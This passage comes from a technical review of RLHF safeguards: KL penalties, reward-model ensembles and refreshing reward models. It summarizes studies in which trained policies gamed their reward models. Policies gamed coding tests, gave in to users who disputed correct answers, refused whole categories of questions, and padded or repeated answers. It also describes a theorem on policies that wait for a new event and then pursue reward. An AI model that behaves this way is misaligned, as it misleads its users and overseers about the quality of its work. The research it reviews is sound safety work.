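The penalty applied on the training questions, but probably more weakly than its weight of 0.2 suggests. "I don't know" earned 0.5 points more than a rejected answer. With the raw scores, the ideal policy could raise the odds of refusing by a factor of at most e^2.5, or about 12. But the training algorithm divided each score by the standard deviation of the scores in its group. In a group split evenly between rejected answers and refusals, the division turns the 0.5-point gap into a gap of 2, and an uneven split makes it larger. The factor then becomes at least e^10,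 or about 22,000. Yue and Vance note that the size of the reward for refusing cancels out within a group, but the effect on the penalty is an inference from their settings.

A policy can also concentrate its divergence on a few tokens. The KL divergence of a whole answer is the sum over its tokens, so 10 nats can mean a shift of 0.01 nats at each of 1,000 tokens or a complete reversal at one. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, found that such a concentrated change could ruin a training run that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The models learned to raise the probability of the few tokens that state the final answer, and eventually gave the same answer to whole batches of different problems.

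Ye and colleagues prevented the collapse by blocking updates from those tokens while still using them to calculate the reward. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for the best version trained on majority votes and 43.9% for one trained on correct answers. Their reward was a vote rather than a learned reward model, so the result concerns where an exploit can concentrate, not how much information leaks.

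The KL penalty also doesn't directly constrain the network's internal activity. It compares output probabilities, and two networks can compute the same probabilities in different ways. A policy could therefore, in principle, represent the reward model in detail without adding any KL divergence. Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't directly encourage such a representation unless it changes the answers, but one common addition to that training does.

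PPO uses a value head, an extra output trained to forecast how well an answer is likely to score. Comparing the actual score with this forecast shows which results were better than expected. Some implementations attach the value head to the policy's own network, so training on its prediction errors also changes the layers that produce the answers. Others avoid this by using a separate network.

| Method | Does predicting the reward train the policy's own layers? |
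|---|---|
| PPO with a shared value head | Yes |
| PPO with a separate value network | No |
| Group-based methods, as in Yue and Vance's runs | No, they compare scores with the group average |
| Direct Preference Optimization | No value head, but the log-ratios themselves are fitted to human choices |
| Best-of-n sampling | No training |

A value head learns the prompt-only term that the log-ratios lack, β ln Z(x), because this term equals the best policy's expected reward after subtracting the KL penalty. In the four-answer example at β = 1, the term is 0.36. The log-ratios are 0.64 for the best answer and −0.36 for the others, so adding 0.36 gives the true scores of 1 and 0. Someone with the policy, the reference policy and an accurate value head could therefore recover the scores themselves as well as their differences. Developers have little use for the head after training, but removing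 it doesn't undo the changes that training it made to the shared layers. How much information about the reward model these layers retain is an open question.

### Large changes at a small KL cost

A KL penalty protects against bad behavior only if staying close to the reference policy is safe. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that staying close can be unsafe when the reference policy is a model trained to imitate people the developers trust.

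A policy can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to the person it imitates, while the policy is far from the person. For example, if a trusted person never presses a certain button, an imitator that can't be sure of this might press it 1% of the time, and a policy trained to stay close to the imitator might do the same. The policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then zero, and the person's divergence from the imitator is 0.01 nats, but the policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

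Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that includes every computable account of how people behave. An account whose program is L bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−L). The argument has four steps.

1. For each account of human behavior, there is a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues a near-maximal reward.
2. The variant's program is longer by Δ bits. These describe the event, the reward function and a number needed to search for a good policy.
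3. The original and the variant have made the same predictions so far, so no amount of past data can separate them. The imitator must keep giving the variants at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the weight.
4. Once the event happens, a trained policy can follow the reward-seeking behavior for the rest of its life at a total cost of about Δ bits of KL divergence.

If Δ is 50 bits, the KL divergence is about 35 nats. At β = 0.1, this gives a one-time penalty of 3.5 points, which an extra 0.01 points of reward per step would offset after 350 steps. More training data hardly helps. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the policy will nearly always have a simple new event to wait for.

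They also trained Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, with a KL penalty for departing from its original version. The original rarely gave simple behaviors a very low probability, and training exploited this. They call the results bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one premise of the theory, that policies with near-maximal reward have short descriptions.

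That premise matters a great deal for reward models. If an agent receives rewards as part of its observations and is trying to maximize their sum, its goal is very simple, so Δ can be small. But a learned reward model may have billions of parameters. If describing it takes billions of bits, the theorem allows billions of bits of divergence, which is too loose a bound to be useful. The theorem is therefore most relevant to long-running agents that can observe their own rewards, and less relevant to a chatbot trained on scores it never sees.

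A small KL allowance can rule out detailed knowledge of a reward model and still leave room for coarse knowledge, such as a simple flaw. A rule such as "always write long answers" is short, so an open-minded imitator can't assign it a very low probability, and a policy can adopt it with little KL divergence. This agrees with the earlier estimate that about 20 bits are enough to single out one of a million kinds of question.

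Replacing KL divergence with another measure may not help. Cohen and colleagues consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give the same event. A limit of 1% would let a policy press the button 1% of the time even if the reference policy were a perfect copy of the trusted person. They instead propose an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, following the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, but exact versions require too much computation, and the researchers had no way to test the idea in practice.

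Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can also earn a large reward with little divergence if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the reference. If very large errors are sufficiently rare (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the penalty lets the best policy reach arbitrarily high true quality.

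For example, suppose the chance that an answer from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t², which is heavy-tailed. One answer in 100 million then scores above 10,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 100 points, with a KL divergence of only 0.13 nats. If scores instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one answer in 100 million scores above about 5.6, and the same shift raises the average by less than 0.06 points. In the heavy-tailed case, the high-scoring 1% of answers can be worthless, while the other 99% are as good as before.

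Those few answers are also more informative than the average suggests. Each is a million times as likely as under the reference policy, a log-ratio of 13.8 nats, which is strong evidence of an error in the reward model. An observer would have to collect about a hundred answers to find one.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, so the catastrophic case doesn't seem to describe those models. They warn that future sources of reward may be different, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. Developers can also rule out unlimited rewards by restricting scores to a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, though the policy can still exploit ordinary errors.

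### Runs with stronger penalties and with none

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues report in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) that a stronger penalty can make later exploitation worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with Direct Preference Optimization at penalty strengths of β = 0.31, 1.0 and 2.38. They then trained each version further on the average score of three small reward models and checked its accuracy on school mathematics problems. Their measure of reward hacking rose with β, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

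The evidence for this is weak. Three values would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The hacking measure is the increase in the reward models' score minus the increase in accuracy, each divided by its starting value, and it counts only the periods when this difference is positive. For most of training the difference was negative, and at the lowest β it fell to about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was close to zero.

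The proposed explanation, that a larger β narrows the range of the model's answers and so makes the reward models easier to fool, also has problems. The three versions had nearly the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the proof offered in support shows entropy rising with β. The researchers also scaled the penalty in the second stage with β, so the versions differed in more than their starting points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that a penalty applied early in training has harmful effects later, though it conceivably could.

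Yue and Vance provide more direct evidence of what a penalty does, because they trained some models without one. In those runs, 22–94% of the answers to new questions differed from the untrained model's, compared with 8–17% under the usual penalty. Two Llama models trained by a lenient judge without the penalty answered 38.6% of new questions correctly, down from 74.9% before training, even when the experimenters prevented them from refusing. Two Qwen models trained in the same way improved by 1.4 points, so removing the penalty did not always lower accuracy.

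In one run, a small Granite model trained without the KL penalty gave the same invented sentence in answer to 590 of 718 new questions, and its judge accepted it. The other two runs of this kind did not do this. With the penalty, no run of the two main models gave the same answer to more than 2.1% of new questions. The missing penalty may not be the whole cause, because the Granite run also used a different model and a more permissive judge than the main experiments.

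A penalty of 0.2 thus seems to have preserved most individual answers while still allowing the models to refuse whole categories of question. The runs without a penalty can't show whether such refusals would spread further once it is removed. The eight models that Yue and Vance saved from those runs refused fewer than 2% of questions, leaving almost no refusals to sort by category. Testing this would require training without a penalty against a judge strict enough to teach refusal.

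## Do reward-model ensembles keep a policy away from parts of the reward?

An ensemble changes the reward scores, while a KL penalty leaves them unchanged and limits how strongly the policy responds to them. How much each ensemble member's score affects the policy depends on the rule that combines the scores.

### Three rules for combining scores

Coste and colleagues compared three rules:

- The mean rule rewards an answer with the average of its scores.
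- The worst-case rule uses the lowest score.
- The variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their average.

Suppose three reward models score two answers, A and B, and λ is 1.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.99 |
| B | 4.5, 1.0, 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

The mean rule ranks B above A because two of the three reward models score B far higher. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty rank A above B because the models disagree so much about B. This caution keeps the policy from exploiting B's high scores if they are errors, but makes it miss a better answer if they are correct.

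Under the variance penalty, a high score from one member can lower an answer's reward. Raising a member's score increases the reward only while that score is less than 1/(2λ) above the average, which is half a point here. B's top score is 1.5 points above the average, so B's reward would be higher if that score were 4.0 instead of 4.5.

The worst-case rule and the variance penalty also require the members' scores to share a zero point for each prompt, as *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out for the worst case. Each reward model's scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt. If the second reward model adds 3 points to both answers above, it still ranks them the same way, but the worst-case scores become 1.9 for A and 3.5 for B. The variance penalty gives 0.79 and 3.83. Both rules now score B higher, while B's lead under the mean rule is still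 one point. Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants by adding a term to the reward models' training that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

### One expression for all three

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one idea. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p given by the members' scores. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The combined reward is the lowest value the adversary can reach:

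minimum over Q of { average score under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

The solution mirrors the best policy under a KL penalty, with the sign of the score reversed. The adversary does best by multiplying each score's probability by e^(−score/β) and rescaling, which shifts weight toward low scores. The combined reward is then

−β ln (average of e^(−score/β)).

If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and the expression gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. In between, the expression expands into a series that begins

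mean − variance / (2β) + …

For a normal distribution the series ends there, and the result is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). A λ of 1 thus corresponds to a β of 0.5. The full expression gives these values for the two answers:

| β | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.89 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.55 |
| 0.1 | 1.97 | 1.11 |

The preference switches from B to A at a β of about 1. At a β of 0.5, B earns 1.55 under the full expression but 0.83 under the variance penalty, which is lower than any member's score for B. Hahami and colleagues call this over-pessimistic because no mixture of the members' scores could be that low. To estimate the variance, they divide by k − 1, where k is the number of members, while Coste and colleagues divide by k. Dividing by k − 1 would lower B's reward further, to −0.25.

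They still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because five scores are too few to estimate much about a distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%. They also suggest using the policy's KL weight as β in this formula, so that λ needs no tuning, though they note that the two need not match. The λ values used in experiments have been far from that default. A KL weight of 0.01 would give a λ of 50, but Coste and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 in some of their runs with that weight.

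The derivation also has an optimistic version, β ln (average of e^(score/β)), which follows from treating the reward as uncertain without assuming an adversary. It raises the reward of answers on which the reward models disagree, and at β = 0.5 it gives B 4.01 points. Reinforcement learning researchers often use disagreement to draw an agent toward what it has not yet explored. An ensemble can therefore encourage or discourage probing, depending on whether disagreement raises or lowers the reward.

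### The experiments of 2023

Coste and colleagues trained a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against ensembles of five much smaller reward models. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labeled the training comparisons and scored the results. In half of the experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean rule did when the labels were noisy. With PPO, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to eliminate it, which lowered the gold score considerably.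 Four or five members were enough, and the fifth added little.

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google reached a more cautious conclusion. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size, all with nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two reward models from different pretrained versions scored the same 16 new answers, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time.

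The pretrained version mattered because reward models built on the same one shared its errors. When one reward model selected an answer, others built on the same pretrained version also overrated it, while those built on other versions scored it much lower. Ensembles drawn from five pretrained versions therefore did better than ensembles that shared one. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n selection by a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with a shared pretrained version and 90% for one with five different versions. The rule for combining scores made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

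Even the more diverse ensembles left many exploits in place. About 8% of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All the ensemble members rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

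Measured overoptimization was lower when the evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble than when it was PaLM 2, a language model that had never been trained on them. An evaluator trained on the ensemble's data can share its errors and so fail to detect them.

### What the members have in common

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, analyse a policy that is optimal for the average score of n reward models under a KL penalty. They assume that developers draw the models independently from the same training process. They prove that, as n grows, the true quality of the policy's answers approaches that of a policy trained on the process's expected score. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. Enlarging the ensemble therefore averages out independent errors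 but does not reduce any error in the expected score.

The proof establishes the rate but does not usefully bound the size of the gap, because the constant in front of the bound could be as large as 110,000 with scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles experimentally.

Using models from different developers removes less of the shared error than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how many independent votes a panel of nine language-model judges was worth and found 2.0 to 2.5. The panel did not do meaningfully better than its best single judge. The standard formula for such a count, the Kish design effect from survey statistics, is

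effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the strongest judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42 on a standard set of preference comparisons, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.42 are worth 2.1 votes by the formula, and a hundred are worth only 2.3. These judges were more accurate than smaller open ones, but they shared more of their remaining errors.

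A policy can learn to exploit these shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded each mathematics solution with the average confidence of four models that it was correct. The models came from different families. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but the policy still exploited it.

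*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared ensembles of four reward models with a single reward model made by merging several specialized subnetworks. The merged model generally led to higher gold scores than the ensembles did with any of the three combination rules. However, the gold model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so the comparison can't reveal errors that come from that data.

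### A jury of five judges

Yue and Vance, whose models learned to withhold the capitals of former states, give the clearest demonstration that a majority vote does not remove uncertainty that the judges share. They formed a jury of five open judges from different developers, which accepted an answer if at least three judges did. They set the judges' thresholds so that the jury accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers, then recorded its verdicts and used them as a fixed key in four training runs for each policy.

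The jury ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any single judge did. It did so 96% of the time for the Qwen policy's answers, compared with 90–94% for single judges, and 90% of the time for the Llama policy's, compared with 82–87%. Yet it rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states for Qwen, and ten for Llama. After training, Qwen refused to name 85% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama 95%, but they refused to name only 14% and 4% of the present-day ones. No single judge at this strictness had made Qwen refuse more than 82% of the former-state capitals.

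Yue and Vance attribute the result to the judges rejecting many of the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. When that judge accepted a correct answer, at least two of the others rejected it only 17–29% of the time. The judges also rejected over a third of the correct answers that a policy had given in all 32 of its samples, so the questions were not simply hard for the policies.

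Majority voting can strengthen a bias that the judges share. Suppose five judges each reject 80% of the correct answers in one category and 10% of those in another, and their decisions within each category are independent. A majority then rejects 94% of the first category and less than 1% of the second, because voting averages out the random variation that had let some answers in the first category through. This calculation is not Yue and Vance's own explanation, and they also adjusted the thresholds to keep the jury's overall acceptance rate fixed.

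A more lenient jury might do less damage. Yue and Vance calculated that a jury allowed to accept as many wrong answers as single judges do at a 50% acceptance rate would reject two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama. Single judges rejected four to eight. Yue and Vance did not train policies with this jury. With single judges, policies lost at most 12% of the category when the judge rejected two or fewer of the twelve answers, and 5–65% when it rejected four to six. The benefit for Qwen could therefore be large, but for Llama it is hard to predict.

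### What reaches the policy

Coste and colleagues measured whether a variance penalty keeps a policy away from answers on which the ensemble's members disagree. During PPO training with clean labels, disagreement about the policy's answers almost tripled under the mean rule but rose only a little under the variance penalty. With noisy labels, disagreement started much higher and grew to about 2.5 times its initial level under the mean rule, but by only 20% under a variance penalty with λ = 0.1.

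This is good evidence that the penalty limits coverage, the set of answers that the reward models score. The policy produces fewer answers that only some members score highly, so it explores less of each member's peculiarities. It still has to produce some disputed answers before it can learn to avoid them. Coste and colleagues also used the same reward models to compute the penalty and to measure disagreement. Reward models built on other pretrained versions might disagree more about the same answers, as they did in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

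The protection applies mainly to answers that a member overrates. The worst-case rule ignores a single member's unusually high score but applies an unusually low one in full. If one member alone gives low scores to answers that open with an apology, every such answer earns that member's score, and the policy learns to stop apologizing. Under the mean rule with five members, the same low scores would have a fifth of the effect. The full expression behaves much like the worst-case rule when β is small. For answer B at β = 0.5, the member that gave it 1.0 accounts for 99% of the effect of a small change in the scores.

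The members' shared preferences reach the policy under all three rules. These include preferences common to the annotators and, when all members train on the same comparisons, can include accidents of that dataset. Averaging can make shared preferences easier to learn. Suppose each member's score is the sum of a shared preference and an independent error, both normally distributed with equal variance. One member's score then carries 0.5 bits about the shared preference, and the average of five carries 1.29 bits. The policy still receives one number per answer, but averaging cancels some of the members' individual errors, so that number carries more information about the annotators' preferences. No experiment has measured this effect in a trained policy.

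Dividing the annotators among the ensemble's members wouldn't protect individual annotators much either. If each of five reward models trains on a fifth of the comparisons, one judgment affects only one model, and averaging reduces its effect to a fifth. But the privacy formula for KL-penalized training implies that a model trained on a fifth of the data is about five times as sensitive to each judgment, which cancels that reduction. Under the worst-case rule, there is no averaging to offset the extra sensitivity, so the privacy guarantee becomes about five times weaker.

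### Disagreement as a source of information

The variance penalty also carries information that a single reward model's score doesn't contain. Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons can disagree most where those comparisons provide little evidence about which answer is better. A policy that learns to avoid disputed answers may therefore also learn where the comparison data are thin. This is an inference that no published experiment appears to have tested on reward models.

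In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the penalty for best-of-n sampling is meant to be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, so a high penalty marks an unfamiliar answer. An older technique, query by committee, uses disagreement among several models to choose which examples to label next. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, attributes high disagreement to sparse data or conflicting signals, though in simulated grid and robot tasks, not language models. Noisy labels raised disagreement from the start of training in Coste and colleagues' experiments, which fits the second cause. A high penalty may therefore also mark places where annotators contradict one another.

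An observer with access to probabilities could in principle separate this information from the average score. Suppose a developer trains one policy with the mean rule and another with the variance penalty, and both reach their optimum. Using the log-ratio method for recovering scores, the observer would find that B leads A by 1.00 point under the first policy and trails by 1.16 under the second. The difference, 2.16, is λ times the gap between the two answers' variances. An observer with only the second policy would need another estimate of the average scores, perhaps from a public reward model trained on similar data.

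*Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) provides related evidence from ordinary classifiers. It tested membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. On most of the datasets, averaging the confidence of several classifiers made predictions more accurate but also made attacks based on that confidence more effective. Attacks that probed the ensemble with altered copies of an example often became less effective. However, attacks on a classifier's confidence are more direct than anything an outsider could do with a policy's answers.

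The closest measured analogue among language models comes from Yue and Vance, whose policies came to refuse a whole category of requests because of their judges' doubts. If reward models disagree mainly about one kind of request, a variance penalty could similarly teach a policy to avoid or hedge on those requests. Outsiders would then be able to tell from its answers where the reward models disagreed.

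However, disagreement between ensemble members doesn't reliably show where training data is sparse. Eisenstein and colleagues recount that Gleave and Irving reported negative results with reward-model ensembles in 2022 and suspected that the cause was the members' shared pretrained model. Coste and colleagues describe the aim of that work as choosing which comparisons to label. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement also can't reveal errors that every member makes. The areas that a policy learns to treat as safe may therefore include the ensemble's worst shared mistakes.

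A single reward model can produce a similar signal. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the reward model's last layer would have to change before an answer moved to the other side of its group's average. The method multiplies the answer's effect on training by 1 − ε/Δ, where Δ is that distance and ε is a tolerance. If Δ is five times ε, the answer keeps 80% of its effect. If Δ is half of ε, the factor is −1, and training pushes the policy in the opposite direction. The method beat a variance-penalized ensemble and other baselines in most settings, as judged by a gold model. Like the variance penalty, it makes the policy's training depend on where the reward model is fragile. Merging reward models into one network, as Fu and Xue do, removes the members' separate scores and therefore the disagreement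 signal, but the merged network still has its own fragile region.

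## What changes when the reward model or the reference policy is replaced during training?

Refreshing the reward model during training exposes the policy to several versions one after another, rather than all at once as in an ensemble, so the policy never trains for long against any single version. Developers can also replace the reference policy during a run, which changes what the KL penalty measures but leaves the reward model as it was.

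### One round of refreshing

In each round, people or a model in their place compare the current policy's answers, and the developers train a new reward model on these judgments, usually together with the earlier ones. They can then continue training the latest policy or start again from the original one. If they start again, the new policy keeps nothing learned from earlier reward models, except what carries over through the new judgments.

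Bai and colleagues adopted refreshing because their reward models became less reliable at high scores, where comparisons were scarce. They began with about 140,000 comparisons of answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Over about five weeks of refreshing, crowdworkers added 22,000 comparisons of answers from the newest policies. Better answers were harder to tell apart, and the final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for answers from the earliest model, 70% for answers picked by best-of-n sampling, and 67% for answers from the refreshed policies.

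To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on equal numbers of comparisons, about 44,000 each. One set of comparisons came entirely from the earliest model, and the other was an even mixture from all three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round, and they showed crowdworkers several versions at once because reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied.

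Wolf and colleagues studied the method with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the gold model judged pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on those judgments, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps with a very small KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

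In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training each reward model on the judgments from all rounds worked best. The gains levelled off after the third round, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

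Policies that continued training from the previous round did much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's answers becoming less varied. Replacing the reward model evidently doesn't undo the effects of training against the old one.

Reward-model updates also have to keep pace with changes in the policy. *CoRe* (2026), a method for training video generators, continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples, because when a generator was trained against a fixed reward model, its high scores stopped reflecting quality after only a few hundred updates.

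### Reward models trained on exploits

A developer can also look for a reward model's errors and train the next version to avoid them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate policy to write answers that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models. Some of the answers it found had no punctuation, and some had random text in the middle.

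They then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an exploit, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and RLHF could run for three times as many steps before the policy began to exploit the reward model. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained against such hardened reward models also tended to stay closer to the reference policy.

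Because this attack looks for disagreement between two reward models, it can miss errors that both make. Beigi, Jin and colleagues raise this objection in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) and find exploits with a different kind of attacking policy. For one comparison, they retrained the reward model on those exploits and then ran RLHF on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often the model gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer, and how often it gamed the tests in coding tasks.

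| | Before RLHF | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to the user | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% |
| Gaming the tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% |

Retraining removed about three-quarters of the first increase and just under half of the second.

When a reward model is retrained to remove known exploits, new ones can replace them. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a model for clinical counseling against a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The policy picked up habits that the reward model rewarded, such as starting about 60% of its replies with "Okay". They collected about 15,000 pairs that contrasted such habits with better replies, added them to the 30,000 original comparisons and retrained the reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly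 changed (78.48% to 78.61%). When they trained a policy against the new version, the policy's score again kept rising while an independent measure of counseling quality rose and then fell, though most of the exploits were different from the earlier ones.

In another of their experiments, the policy trained on whole conversations but kept the original reward model, and some of the old exploits came back. This suggests that many exploits are specific to one version of the reward model, not to the task. However, the evidence is weak because it comes from single runs and from lists that a language model compiled by reading 32 replies at a time.

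The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other may settle into exploitation that is harder to notice. This exploitation could be present even if measured accuracy stays the same.

### How the policy influences its next reward model

The policy writes the answers that people judge in each round, so it influences the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyzes this influence mathematically. If a policy were trained to maximize its reward from the next reward model, its gradient would have the usual term, which favors answers that score well now, and a second term, which accounts for how the policy's answers change the next reward model. Ordinary training omits the second term, so the policy can concentrate on answers that the reward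 model overrates, and retraining on those answers can strengthen the error. In small simulations, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true preferences.

Their remedy adds back an estimate of the missing part. In its simplest form, it takes the change in each answer's score since the previous version of the reward model and adds a multiple of that change to the current score. With a multiple of 1, an answer whose score has just dropped from 3 to 2 is treated as a 1, because it was overrated before retraining. In an experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a form of the remedy adapted to pairwise comparisons beat ordinary refreshing in 54.6% of the cases that had a winner. A form that could consult the simulated judge directly won 63.2%.

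The correction probably lets the policy learn more about its graders, though nobody seems to have measured this. The difference between two versions of the reward model shows where new judgments contradicted the old version. Ordinary refreshing gives the policy only the new scores, whereas this method includes the difference in the reward.

### Does refreshing hide or reveal what the trainers want?

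Refreshing may hide information. If a policy has learned an error that only one version of the reward model makes, the next version no longer rewards it. Restarting from the original policy also removes the error from the weights, so an outsider can't find it there. The changing exploits that Baldo and colleagues describe fit this account.

Replacing the reward model during training may reveal information to the policy, because successive reward models have different accidental errors but all learn from people with roughly the same wishes. Training against one version after another should therefore leave the policy with less information about any one reward model and more about the people they all learn from. No published experiment appears to have tested this argument on a trained policy.

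A fixed reward model limits what the policy can learn about the annotators. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so a reward model trained on 140,000 comparisons can pass on at most 140,000 bits about the people who made them, however many answers it scores. Bai and colleagues' 22,000 new comparisons raised that limit to 162,000 bits. The limit provably holds if the annotators' choices reach the policy by no other route, but actual leakage may be far below it.

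Second, the new judgments cover the kinds of answers the policy now gives, and early comparisons may be a poor guide to how annotators would judge those answers. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's scores on answers that policies produced during training moved closer with each round to those of the gold model, the simulated judge, so the policy received more accurate feedback in later rounds.

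Third, comparisons between two good answers reveal annotators' smaller preferences. Suppose annotators like hedged answers slightly more than confident ones. If one answer is 4 points better for other reasons, it wins 98% of the time, and this preference hardly affects the result. If the answers are otherwise equal, the preference determines which one wins more often. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison's information about a small preference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first answer wins. This is 0.25 for equal answers and 0.018 for a 4-point gap, so the close comparison is about 14 times as informative. As a policy improves, more of the comparisons are close.

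Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two models. Both models' scores for the policy rose until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave it higher scores than the other did. The early gains thus came from preferences both models had learned, while some of the later gains came from errors in the model used in training. Bai and colleagues caution that two such models can also share errors.

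Refreshing a reward model can also leave some of its errors in place. Wolf and colleagues started every reward model from the same pretrained network, and errors that come from the network can survive every round, as they did in ensembles that shared one. Annotators' habits can persist too. When Bai and colleagues first reviewed their crowdworkers, about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, and their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Successive reward models may therefore keep reflecting the taste of a small group. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes chat models in commercial use, found that each new batch of comparisons contained fairly distinct preferences, while the labels remained consistent over time. New batches thus added information about what people wanted without contradicting earlier ones.

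Refreshing the reward model with new comparisons reveals nothing about a trait that every answer has. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) studied a bias that training amplified until nearly all of the best policy's answers showed it. When a language model ranked that policy's answers for the next round, the preferred and rejected answers usually both had the bias, so the ranking didn't show whether the judge favored it. Half of all random pairs differ in a trait that a policy shows half the time, but only 9.5% differ in one it shows 95% of the time. Later rounds reduced the amplification, but they also brought smaller gains in quality. Showing annotators answers from several policies, as Bai and colleagues did, should reveal more because more of the pairs differ.

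Bukharin et al. and Baldo et al. retrained their reward models without new human judgments, so their methods can remove a model's errors without raising the limit on what the policy could learn about the annotators. Retraining on automatically labeled exploits therefore looks better than repeated human feedback for keeping annotators' preferences private, although it can bring in the labeling model's preferences.

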